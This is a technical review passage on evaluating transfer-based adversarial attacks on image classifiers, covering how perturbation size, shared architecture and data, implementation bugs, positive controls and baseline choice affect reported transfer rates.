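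### Two attacks with the same budget and white-box success

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost never transfer. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the first network's loss for the target label. His version lowers

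$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten, and y is the correct label. The second term rewards perturbations that leave the other networks' answers correct. He then tested both attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and counted only answers with the target label.

| Limit on the perturbation | Attack | White-box success | Transfer rate |
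|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm of 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞ norm of 8/255 | Modified PGD | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2 norm of 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2 norm of 2.5 | Modified PGD | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Both attacks had the same limit, step size and number of steps, and nearly the same white-box success, yet one transferred on about half of the images and the other on fewer than one in a hundred. So neither the budget nor white-box success determines how well an attack transfers. The FGSM results in the 2026 benchmark also showed this for white-box success. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggested that white-box success and transfer might be inversely related, because FGSM transferred well but was the least likely of the tested attacks to fool the network used to make the examples.

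The 52.1% is also too high for general damage to explain. If the targets were evenly distributed and damage made the new network misclassify every image at random, it would choose the target only 11.1% of the time.

However, the modified attack does more than remove the shared part of PGD. Its second term also pushes the image towards the correct label on ten networks very similar to the victim, which may protect the image from damage. The 51-point difference could therefore overstate how much the shared directions contribute in ordinary PGD. Nakkiran also does not report untargeted errors or the final norms of the two perturbations, which may differ in size within the same limit.

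He also tested for useful information in the perturbations. He perturbed each training image towards the next class in the list, gave it that class as its new label, so that a cat was labelled "deer", for example, and trained a new network on the results. If the perturbations had only damaged the images, the network could only have learned to label cats as deer, and it should have done very badly on clean images with correct labels. With ordinary L∞ PGD, it classified 23.7% of them correctly, more than the 10% expected from guessing. With the modified attack, it classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%.

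Ordinary PGD had therefore added patterns that people can't see but that help to identify real members of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues, who devised this test, call such patterns non-robust features. They replied that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between these features and transfer. If they are right, the shared weakness comes from something both networks learned from the data.

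### How far the size of the perturbation explains transfer

Attacks with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in L2 norm. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks by root mean square error (RMSE), the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. With an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the RMSE was around 7 for PGD, around 12 for its momentum variants, and close to the maximum of 16 for FGSM.

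Chen and colleagues then ran seven optimisation methods on four surrogates and tested the images on nine victims. They stopped each attack at the same surrogate loss, so that no method had a stronger effect on the surrogate. Methods that produced a larger RMSE generally transferred better, and adding a term that rewarded a larger RMSE increased transfer in every case. When they fixed the RMSE at 15, almost all the methods transferred about equally well.

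*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites Chen and colleagues' result as a correlation between transfer and the L∞ norm, but Chen and colleagues kept the L∞ limit fixed and varied the L2 norm. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real computer vision systems, also found that L2 matters more than L∞. The L∞ norm had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the misclassification rate, and almost none after the study removed the part of L∞ that L2 could predict.

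A link between the L2 norm and transfer doesn't imply that the errors come from image damage, because a larger perturbation also goes further in any shared direction. The seven methods that Chen and colleagues compared also differ mainly in how they turn gradients into steps. Attacks that change what the gradient measures can transfer very differently at the same norm.

Zhao and colleagues' results include such a case. They attacked a ResNet-50 at 16/255, using 5,000 photographs that that model and the three victim models in the table had all classified correctly. The RMSE values are approximate conversions from their average signal-to-noise ratios.

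| Attack | RMSE | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| DI, which resizes and pads the image at random | 10.2 | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| AA, which changes features in an inner layer | 11.9 | 43.5% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 55.8% | 85.7% | 78.1% |

DI's perturbations had almost the same L2 norm as PGD's but transferred much better. MI-FGSM's were over 40% larger than DI's and transferred less well. Experimenters should therefore report the L2 norm and match it where possible, but a difference in norm doesn't automatically explain a difference in transfer.

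The perturbation budget can also affect which attack looks best. Zhao and colleagues varied it for five attacks that use a trained network to generate perturbations. GAPF was far ahead at small budgets, where the others transferred poorly. A curve over several budgets is more informative than a single result at 16/255.

### Whether the models make the same mistake

Two models that share a specific weakness should often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea in 2014, and *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) developed it into a measure. The measure uses images that both models classify correctly and whose perturbed versions fool the surrogate. If the victim also misclassifies the perturbed version, it makes either the "same mistake" as the surrogate or a "different mistake".

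On three ten-class datasets, most transferred examples caused the same mistake, meaning that the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The rate of same mistakes correlated with the victim's total error rate at above 0.99. In one experiment with targeted PGD from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16, the victim misclassified 676 images that had fooled the surrogate, and 426 of those errors (63%) were the same mistake. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 11% would match. When Waseda and colleagues computed the perturbations on a DenseNet-121 as well, agreement rose to 80%.

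The chance level needs care, because errors are rarely spread evenly. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of the two models' errors that go to label k, models that err independently agree with probability

$$\sum_k p_k q_k$$

If two models each give the label "harp" to 80% of the images they get wrong, they will agree by chance on at least 64% of the images they both get wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where one attack, CDA, made a model label almost every image "harp". Models might agree on "harp" because they respond similarly to a striped pattern, which needn't be tailored to the photograph or come from a surrogate.

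Researchers should also calculate the shares separately for each correct label, since networks may confuse cats with dogs under almost any disturbance. A more direct check is to compare the models' agreement under the attack with their agreement under noise or flipped perturbations. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. Two models may therefore fail on the same images, and perhaps in the same way, even when the disturbance is unrelated to any attack.

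Two models making different mistakes on the same image does not prove that the image is damaged either. Waseda and colleagues found different mistakes even between networks with the same design and starting weights, and larger perturbations did not make them rarer. They also built single perturbations that pushed a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 towards two different labels chosen in advance, with a success rate above 90% on CIFAR-10. In a version of the retraining test, new networks could usually learn from these images with either set of labels, although one ResNet-18 scored 10.2%, no better than guessing. One perturbation can therefore contain useful patterns of two classes. Two models may respond to different parts of the same perturbation, so counting only shared mistakes could understate the transfer.

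### Shared architecture, shared components and shared data

A high transfer rate may also depend on the models being similar in a way that the claim doesn't mention. If a paper claims that an attack works on unknown systems, but every victim it tested shares the surrogate's design or training images, the result may not hold for a victim that shares neither. The tested models would still have a weakness in common, but a narrower one than the paper claims.

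Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the role of architecture with an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. At 4/255, their seven attacks transferred from the ordinary to the robust network on 0.4% to 2.2% of images, and in the other direction on 1.4% to 6.4%. They conclude that sharing an architecture is not enough for transfer. The ordinary-to-robust results support this, since the attacks did fool the ordinary surrogate. The robust-to-ordinary results are weaker evidence because the attacks fooled the robust surrogate on at most 32.2% of images, so most of the attacks had little to transfer.

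Architecture may still affect transfer in this experiment. PGD from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, twice the 2.8% average between ordinary networks of different designs at the same budget. At 16/255, PGD from the robust Swin-B fooled the ordinary Swin-B on 95.6% of images, compared with 68.0% to 79.0% for the three other designs. Isolating the effect of architecture would require victims trained the same way on the same data, some with the surrogate's design and some without.

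The surrogate's training method can strongly affect transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained victim that misclassified 22.2% of the unperturbed images. PGD and 22 other attacks raised this error rate to at most 26.0%, and some didn't raise it at all. RFA, the only attack with an adversarially trained surrogate, raised it to 62.0%. Its perturbations were no larger in L2 norm than those of CDA, which reached 26.0%, so perturbation size can't explain the difference. This fits a weakness that robust networks share, although a flipped control would still be useful.

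Shared components can have a similar effect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Their attack on one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers, or none, on 80.4% of images in an untargeted test at 4/255 and 82.3% in a targeted test at 16/255. The untargeted figure includes some errors the attack didn't cause, since the purified systems classified only 87.0% to 97.8% of the original images correctly. General damage is a poor explanation for the targeted result, but the surrogate and victims all used the same ResNet-50 classifier.

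Wang, Zheng and colleagues respond that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable. When they used a simple averaging filter as the surrogate purifier, the attack fooled a system with DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. This shows that a shared classifier is not enough for transfer, but it may still be necessary. Giving the victim systems a separately trained classifier would test whether it is.

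Training data is the most common similarity between networks, because most studies download several that were trained on ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that this has probably led to overly optimistic estimates of transfer. The MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues suggests the effect can be large. Perturbations from network A, at their original size, caused over four times as many errors in B, which shared A's training images, as in C, which shared only A's design.

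Inkawhich and colleagues went further and used models that shared no training images or labels. FDA still reached targeted success rates above 50% for four of the eleven class pairs, so attacks can transfer without shared data. But they did not run the same attacks on victims trained on the surrogate's classes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much shared data inflates the usual rates. They also sent clean images to the victims beforehand to find related classes, which gave the attacker more information than in a strict transfer attack.

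## Implementation errors and the checks that expose them

All the controls described so far rely on code that perturbs images, saves them, loads them and sends them to a victim. A mistake in any of these steps can change the transfer rate without producing an error message. A broken attack usually lowers the rate, and researchers will probably search for the cause because they tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them. A fault in how the victim loads its images can raise the rate, and researchers have less reason to question a higher rate.

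### Positive controls on the surrogate

The saved images should still fool the surrogate, which the experimenter can check by loading them from disk and testing the surrogate as if it were one of the victims. An iterated attack with a budget of 16/255 should fool an ordinary, undefended network on almost every image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. If the attack works in memory but not from disk, the fault is in the saving or loading.

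Readers can apply the same check to published tables. Wang and colleagues also tested SVRE, which attacks several surrogates at once and corrects for differences between their gradients. In the untargeted test, it fooled each of its four surrogates on at least 98.8% of images. In the targeted test, it produced the target label on only 9.0% to 50.2% of images for the same four networks, while the basic ensemble attack reached about 99% on three of them. If these networks were again the surrogates, targeted SVRE failed its positive control, and its targeted success rate of 0.6% on ViT is poor evidence about whether such examples transfer.

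Success on the surrogate should also rise with the budget, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget until it reaches 100%. An attack with no limit should always succeed, since it could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. Even a budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guessing against the best attack of that size.

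An unlimited attack can fail even when the code is correct. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran such an attack on ten images for each of six published robust models. It failed on at least two images for every model, and on all ten for one model. They attribute such failures to flat regions of the loss, where the gradient gives the attack no useful direction. Anyone who uses a robust network as a surrogate should therefore try a different loss function before concluding that the code is broken.

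An iterated attack should do better than a one-step attack on the surrogate, and doubling the number of steps should make little difference once the attack has converged. If the iterated attack does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. In an untargeted attack, the surrogate's loss for the correct label should rise at most steps. If it jumps up and down, the step size may be too large.

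### Positive controls on the victim

Measuring white-box success tests the attack and the saved files, but not the code that runs the victim. The simplest check on that code is to compare the victim's accuracy on clean images with its published accuracy. If the two networks have compatible designs, the experimenter can also load the surrogate's weights into the script that normally runs the victim. The success rate should then match the original white-box rate.

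A direct attack on the victim is another positive control. It breaks the rules of a strict transfer attack, but the experimenter uses it only to test the code. Pintor and colleagues retested a defence that compresses images as JPEGs before classifying them and adds a layer that distorts gradients. Perturbations computed on an undefended version of the network left the defended network's accuracy at 51% or 70%, depending on the loss function. A direct attack that worked around both obstacles reduced it to 1%. The victim was therefore vulnerable, and the low transfer rate came from the perturbations.

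The most complete check is to reproduce a known transfer rate, because this tests the surrogate, the attack, the saved files and the victim together. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, Wang and colleagues report transfer rates of 36.5% for iterated FGSM and 57.9% for its momentum version. A rerun with the same images, weights and settings should come very close to these figures. With a different sample of 1,000 similar images, chance could shift the first figure by about four percentage points.

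Two networks called ResNet-50 can behave differently because their weights differ. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used software library, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes the networks more robust. A mismatch may therefore come from the weights rather than a bug.

The victim in this check should also respond strongly to the attack. The adversarially trained network in the same benchmark would be a bad choice. Its score under simple attacks stays close to 40%, probably because of its errors on clean images, so an attack that left every image unchanged might reproduce the published figure.

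### Which tests from the defence checklist carry over

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for white-box tests of defences. They warn against following it mechanically and say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. Several of the tests require white-box access to the attacked model, so in a transfer experiment they apply to the surrogate but not the victim.

| Test | On the surrogate | On the victim |
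|---|---|---|
| An iterated attack beats a one-step attack | Should hold | Often fails |
| A larger budget causes more errors | Should hold | Usually holds, but a small drop does not prove a fault |
| An unlimited attack always succeeds | Should hold on an undefended network | Need not hold |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | Should hold after convergence | Need not hold |
| A direct attack beats a transfer attack | Does not apply | Should hold for the same victim and images |
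| The attack beats random noise | Should hold | May fail if the attack does not transfer |

In the 2026 benchmark, iterated FGSM beat one-step FGSM on the ResNet-50 surrogate but lost to it on all twelve victims. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps adapt the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the victims lack. Someone who expected the iterated attack to win on the victims would mistake this result for a bug.

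Direct and transferred attacks are best compared image by image. If transferred perturbations fool the victim model on many images where the direct attack fails, the direct attack is probably weak or faulty, even if its average success rate is higher.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend validating a new attack on models that are known to be insecure or have deliberately been made so. In a transfer experiment, a lightly retrained copy of the surrogate can serve this purpose. If an attack fails to transfer even to such a similar model, it probably contains a mistake.

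### Common bugs and the checks that miss them

No single check catches every bug. The table lists seven common bugs, each with one check that should reveal it and one that can pass even when the bug is present.

| Bug | Likely symptom | Check that catches it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input scaling | Error rates don't fit the stated budget | Measuring the change in the saved files | Random noise drawn by the same code |
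| Swapped colour channels in the victim's input | Higher clean error | Comparing clean accuracy with the published figure | White-box success |
| Shifted label numbers in the victim's output | Clean error and untargeted transfer rate both near 100% | Comparing clean accuracy with the published figure | White-box success |
| Victim left in training mode | Answers change from run to run | Running the same images twice in different batches | Measuring the change in the saved files |
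| Unequal resizing of clean and attacked images | Extra errors without any perturbation | Zero-budget run | Clean error measured on the original files |
| Unrounded pixel values | The attack works better in memory than from disk | Retesting the saved files | White-box success measured in memory |
| Victim used as surrogate by mistake | Transfer rate almost equal to white-box success | Comparing the two models' weights | Random noise of the same size |

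Some ImageNet models reserve the first position for a "background" label, which shifts every other label by one. If uncorrected, this shift makes nearly every answer look wrong in an untargeted test, which can suggest perfect transfer. It also makes nearly every success in a targeted test look like a failure, which can suggest no transfer.

Training mode changes how two common components behave. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random. Batch normalisation rescales each image's features using the other images in the batch, so an image's predicted label can depend on which images it is processed with. The transfer rate could rise because the network might make more errors in general. It could also fall, because batch normalisation could remove some of the effect that the perturbations have in common when every image in the batch has been attacked.

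Testing only on the clean-correct subset can hide some of these bugs. Suppose a script swaps the red and blue channels before passing an image to the victim. If the experimenter selects the images with the same script, the test set will contain only images that the victim classifies correctly in the wrong colours. Its clean error on them is zero, so the only sign of the bug is the large number of images that the filter removed. The experimenter should therefore compare the fraction removed with the victim's published error rate.

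### The zero-budget run

A zero-budget run sends unperturbed images through the complete attack pipeline. The experimenter sets ε to zero and leaves everything else as it was, including the attack code, the file format and the script that runs the victim. Three comparisons then help to locate a fault:

1. Each saved image should match its original in every pixel value. If it doesn't, the attack or the saving code is changing images for some other reason.
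2. The victim should give each saved image the same label that it gave the original in the clean run. If the files match but the labels don't, the two runs load or resize the images differently, or the victim's answers are random.
3. The victim's accuracy should match its published accuracy on similar images. If the first two comparisons succeed but this one fails, both runs may share a fault, such as shifted labels.

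Suppose a victim misclassifies 50 of 1,000 photographs in the clean run, 90 in the zero-budget run and 190 under attack. The pipeline adds 40 errors without any perturbation, so much of the 140-error increase from the clean run to the attack run may have nothing to do with the attack.

Some attack code returns the original image immediately when ε is zero, which skips the steps being tested. Setting ε to 0.1/255 avoids this. The change is too small to survive rounding to whole pixel values, so the saved files should still match the originals. The test also reveals code that cuts off decimals instead of rounding, because a pixel value of 100 that drops to 99.9 would be saved as 99.

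A run with a perturbation budget of zero cannot reveal a mistake in the size of the budget, because zero is the same in any unit. It also cannot reveal a gradient with the wrong sign or a surrogate that is actually the same model as the victim.

### A budget in the wrong units

Most networks expect normalised inputs. The loading code subtracts a mean m from each pixel value x and divides by a standard deviation s:

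$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

If the attack adds ε to z instead of x, the pixel value changes by only sε. For a budget of 8/255 and a standard deviation of 0.225, the actual change is

$$0.225 \times \frac{8}{255} = \frac{1.8}{255}$$

The paper would report a budget more than four times the one the attack used. Under the linear model, the attack would have 22.5% of its intended effect.

Random noise drawn by the same code also shrinks to 1.8/255, so the noise control does not reveal the fault. A white-box success check can miss it too. An intended budget of 16/255 would shrink to 3.6/255, and in the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues described earlier, all seven attacks still fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on at least 94% of images at a slightly larger budget of 4/255.

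The experimenter can expose the fault by subtracting each original from its attacked version in the saved files and recording the largest change. For the intended budget of 8/255, an FGSM attack should produce changes of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, but the faulty code produces changes of 2 after rounding. Reproducing a known transfer rate should also expose the problem, because transfer is usually more sensitive to the budget than white-box success is.

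Clipping in the wrong units has the opposite effect. Suppose the mean is 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.225, and the code clips the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1. Every pixel value below 0.45 then becomes 0.45, and every value above 0.675 becomes 0.675. The victim may misclassify many of these washed-out images, and the errors look like successful transfer. Noise processed by the same code would cause similar errors, and so would a run with a budget of zero.

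### Testing the saved files

An attack usually works with decimal pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues found that several studies test the decimal versions directly. They recommend saving adversarial examples in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them, because an attacker would normally have to send an image file.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers when saving an image changes each value by at most 0.5, about 3% of a budget of 16. The effect should be small for attacks that use most of their budget. It can be serious for attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, since many of their changes may be below 0.5 and disappear. Rounding can also push a perturbation slightly over a budget that isn't a whole number. For example, a limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of 7.65 on the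 scale from 0 to 255, which becomes 8 in the file.

PNG is better than JPEG for a controlled experiment because it preserves the rounded values exactly. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it can weaken the perturbation, damage the photograph or change some pixels by more than the budget allows. If a study uses JPEG because real attackers would, the clean and noisy images should go through the same compression. The zero-budget run then measures how many errors the compression alone causes.

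### Missing preprocessing

Deployed classifiers often resize and crop an image before classifying it. Li and colleagues found that many earlier transfer studies skipped these steps when they tested adversarial images on the victim model, while others only resized the images to the model's input size. For their benchmark, TA-Bench, they restored each victim's official preprocessing. A ResNet-50, for example, received images resized to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped to the central 224 by 224.

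The victims' average accuracy under iterated FGSM was 87.79% with this preprocessing and 86.16% without it. Li and colleagues conclude that leaving out the preprocessing overstates how vulnerable the victims are, and they saw similar results with other surrogates and attacks.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixel values, which can cancel some of a fine-grained perturbation, and may also disrupt its fit to the victim's filters. But part of the 1.63-point difference could be clean error. The victims classified all the test images correctly before the attack, presumably with their normal preprocessing, and without it they may misclassify some of these images even unperturbed. Running the unperturbed images with and without that preprocessing would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

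The attacker does not know the victim's preprocessing, so the attack should not use it. Li and colleagues recommend resizing images to the surrogate's default size without cropping them.

### Attack code that returns the wrong image

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the image from the last step, even if that image failed and an earlier one had succeeded. They call this a silent success. It affected 23% of images in their retest of one defence with a noisy loss, and 33% in another.

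This fault matters less when the surrogate is an ordinary network. The same authors detected no silent successes when they attacked an undefended network. In a transfer experiment, returning the last image can also be reasonable, since the image that works best on the surrogate may not transfer best. The experimenter should use the same rule for every attack and must not use the victim's answers to choose which step to keep.

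AutoAttack, a package that combines several attacks, returns the original image if it can't fool the surrogate, which Pintor and colleagues say has led to flawed transfer tests. This matters for transfer because a perturbation that failed on the surrogate might still have fooled the victim. If AutoAttack succeeds on 60% of images with a robust surrogate, the other 40% reach the victim unperturbed, so the transfer rate on initially correct images can't exceed 60%. Counting the saved files that are identical to their originals exposes this problem.

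The same paper proposes six automatic indicators of attack failure. Four are useful on a surrogate without much adjustment:

- The gradient is zero, or the code cannot compute it.
- Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average.
- The loss still improves noticeably during the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
- An attack without a size limit fails.

The silent-success indicator is also useful if the experimenter intends to keep the best image. The remaining indicator detects images that fool a surrogate but not the target. Such images are a warning sign in a test of a defence, where the attack should be aimed at the target itself, but in a transfer experiment they only mean that the attack didn't transfer.

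Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair tests of seven defences, with 100 images for each. Accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% in the largest correction and from 32% to 0% in the smallest. They chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown the original tests to be wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. A test that triggers none of the indicators could still contain an error they don't cover.

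### Different libraries, different attacks

Two libraries can give the same name to attacks of very different strength. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation had found. They scored each implementation by how closely it matched these minimum sizes, with 100% for a perfect match. The experiments measured white-box strength, not transfer.

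APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, produced some of the largest differences between implementations. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the L1 norm, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART version 26%. ART restarted the attack five times by default, while the original ran it once. Every attack was allowed 2,000 passes through the network, so ART's version used them up before it could search for smaller perturbations.

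The original code did badly elsewhere, scoring 39.1% on ImageNet with an L∞ limit, against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The two versions used different default loss functions. Neither gap has to come from a programming error, but using the weaker version as a comparison attack would make almost any new attack look better. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. For instance, one implementation crashed unless its starting points had fooled the model on every image, though a crash is easier to notice than a poor default.

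Their unlimited test also exposed weak implementations. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images, depending on the norm, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The limit on the number of passes may have contributed to these low success rates. The rates don't show which version of an attack transfers best, so an experimenter who changes libraries should reproduce a known transfer rate again.

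Faults in a benchmark can affect every study that relies on it. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini published a critique of DeepSec, a platform that tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models. Pintor and colleagues describe DeepSec's problems as implementation errors and badly configured attacks. Cinà and colleagues add that it used a single, arbitrary perturbation budget. A test at only one budget can't show whether an attack's success rises with the budget as it should.

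### One line of code in Sabre

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defence that filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The paper that introduced Sabre reported that attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images. This was a test of a defence and not a transfer study, but several of the same positive controls would have raised doubts about it:

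- With a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey, the reported accuracy was still about 92.66%.
- On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps.
- PGD with 100 steps did less damage than one-step FGSM.
- On MNIST, attacks succeeded against the authors' own adversarially trained network over 70% of the time, while the established figure was about 11%.

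The cause was a wrapper around the filter that replaced its gradient with a crude approximation. Such wrappers help when a filter has no useful gradient, but this filter had one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he increased the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

Two revised versions of Sabre followed, and each contained a new obstacle to the attack. The first rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed in the wrong direction almost everywhere. The second used rounding with a zero gradient, and the defence appeared to reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini disabled the rounding while computing the perturbations and restored it for the final test, and the accuracy fell back to 0%.

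The authors defended the result at a budget of 0.5 by arguing that a particular attack may miss a successful perturbation that exists. That is true, but an attack that can't find an error with such a large budget is a poor measure of the model's robustness. They also said that Sabre removes noise from clean and attacked inputs alike, and that the higher accuracy under attack reflects noise in the clean inputs. That doesn't explain why accuracy fell to zero once the attack used the correct gradient.

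In a transfer experiment, the effect of the faulty wrapper would have depended on whether Sabre was the surrogate or the victim. With Sabre as the surrogate, the attack would have used bad gradients, and white-box success on Sabre would have been suspiciously low. With Sabre as the victim, the model would have classified images exactly as before, because the wrapper altered only the gradient. The fault would then have affected only a direct attack on Sabre, which the experimenter might have used as a positive control.

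## Choosing the attacks and surrogates to compare against

Tests with noise, flipped perturbations and untrained surrogates can show that an attack transfers and that the transfer depends on something the surrogate learned. An old method such as iterated FGSM may pass the same tests, so passing them doesn't show that a new attack is better. Showing that requires comparing it with a strong attack, using the same images, perturbation budget, surrogate, number of steps, gradient computations per step and tuning effort for both. A difference in any of these could otherwise account for the improvement.

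### Averaging 20 gradients per step

Most of an attack's running time usually goes into computing gradients, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. A hypothetical new attack adds a correction to every step, which it computes from 20 randomly altered copies of the image. The baseline is the momentum attack MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step. The table gives invented results for ten steps.

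| Attack | Gradients per image | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 40% |
| New attack | 200 | 58% |
| MI-FGSM, averaging over the same 20 copies | 200 | 56% |

The third row is the fair comparison because it keeps the copies and the averaging and leaves out only the correction. Against that row, the correction adds 2 percentage points. The other 16 points of the 18-point gap between the first two rows come from averaging.

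Averaging can help any attack. Let s be the part of the gradient that all the copies share and nᵢ the random part for copy i. The average over N copies is

$$\bar{g} = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

If the random parts are independent, their standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √N, so 20 copies reduce it to 22% of its original size. If the victim responds to s but not to the random part, the attack will transfer better.

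Running MI-FGSM for 200 steps would also equalise the number of gradients, but it would be a weak comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within ten steps and that further steps can reduce transfer. The comparison attack should use its 200 gradients in whichever way gives the best transfer.

Some attacks require computation that a count of gradients per image leaves out. An attack may first fine-tune the surrogate, or train a generator that then perturbs each image in a single pass. For these attacks, it is best to report the computation used for training separately from the computation used per image.

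### Attacks stopped too early

The right number of steps depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues say that an unreasonably low step limit is a major pitfall in evaluating robustness. They ran their momentum attacks for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50, so that each could converge. Stopping every attack at 10 steps would have favoured the momentum attacks.

Targeted attacks usually need more steps, because the perturbation has to move the image towards a particular class, not just away from the correct one. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. A new targeted attack that runs for 300 steps should therefore not be compared with an old one that stopped after 10.

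White-box success is a poor guide to when a targeted attack has run long enough, because further steps may still improve transfer after the surrogate assigns the target label to every image. A plot of transfer rate against the number of steps is more informative, but a strict transfer attack can't use the victim models' outputs to choose the stopping point. The experimenter can make the plot with other models and keep the victims for the final test.

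Even 300 steps were not enough for some attacks in the benchmark. ILPD and BFA, two attacks on the surrogate's inner layers, made the surrogate itself predict the target label on only 14.2% and 24.8% of images. Wang and colleagues conclude that objectives designed for targeted attacks consistently beat these untargeted ones, but this is weak evidence of progress because both untargeted attacks failed the positive control.

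### Claimed gains in TA-Bench

Li and colleagues tested many of these comparisons in their 2023 benchmark, TA-Bench, using ten models that included convolutional networks, vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer. They used each model in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as victims. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and iterative attacks ran for 100 steps.

Li and colleagues first examined three methods that compute several gradients per step: variance tuning (VT), IR and TAIG. VT computes 20. For each method, they built a simpler attack that altered the image in the same way and computed the same number of gradients, but left out the method's main idea. All three simpler attacks transferred better on average than the methods they imitated. Li and colleagues conclude that the most effective part of these methods may be averaging gradients over altered copies of the image, rather than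 the ideas that the original papers emphasised.

They also searched for the best combination of input transformations and optimisers. The winner makes five changes to iterated FGSM:

- It adds uniform noise to the image.
- It drops random patches of the perturbation.
- It resizes and pads the image at random, as in the attack DI.
- It shifts the image.
- It uses a form of momentum that looks ahead along the previous gradient.

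This combination reduced the victims' accuracy to an average of 42.42% over the ten surrogates, compared with 91.58% for iterated FGSM. Li and colleagues used only one altered copy at each step, so the improvement did not come from averaging more gradients per step. Two other versions of momentum gave nearly the same accuracy, 42.45% and 42.46%. Adding more transformations did not always help. Scaling the image raised the victims' accuracy to 43.12%, and Admix, which also mixes in other images, raised it to 44.11%.

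Li and colleagues then added published methods to both iterated FGSM and the best combination. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Added method | With iterated FGSM | With the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| Average of all ten | NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| Average of all ten | FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
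| Average of all ten | ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| ResNet-50 | RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| ResNet-50 | DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| ResNet-50 | MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |
| DeiT-B | None | 90.28% | 36.58% |
| DeiT-B | SE | 89.18% | 18.61% |

NAA, FIA and ILA++ all change the surrogate's inner features. With iterated FGSM as the base, NAA adds 19 points, which seems a large advance. With the stronger combination as the base, NAA's advantage disappears, FIA makes the attack much weaker, and ILA++ still adds about one point. Some of these methods may duplicate what the combination already does. FIA, for instance, averages over randomly masked images, which is similar to dropping patches.

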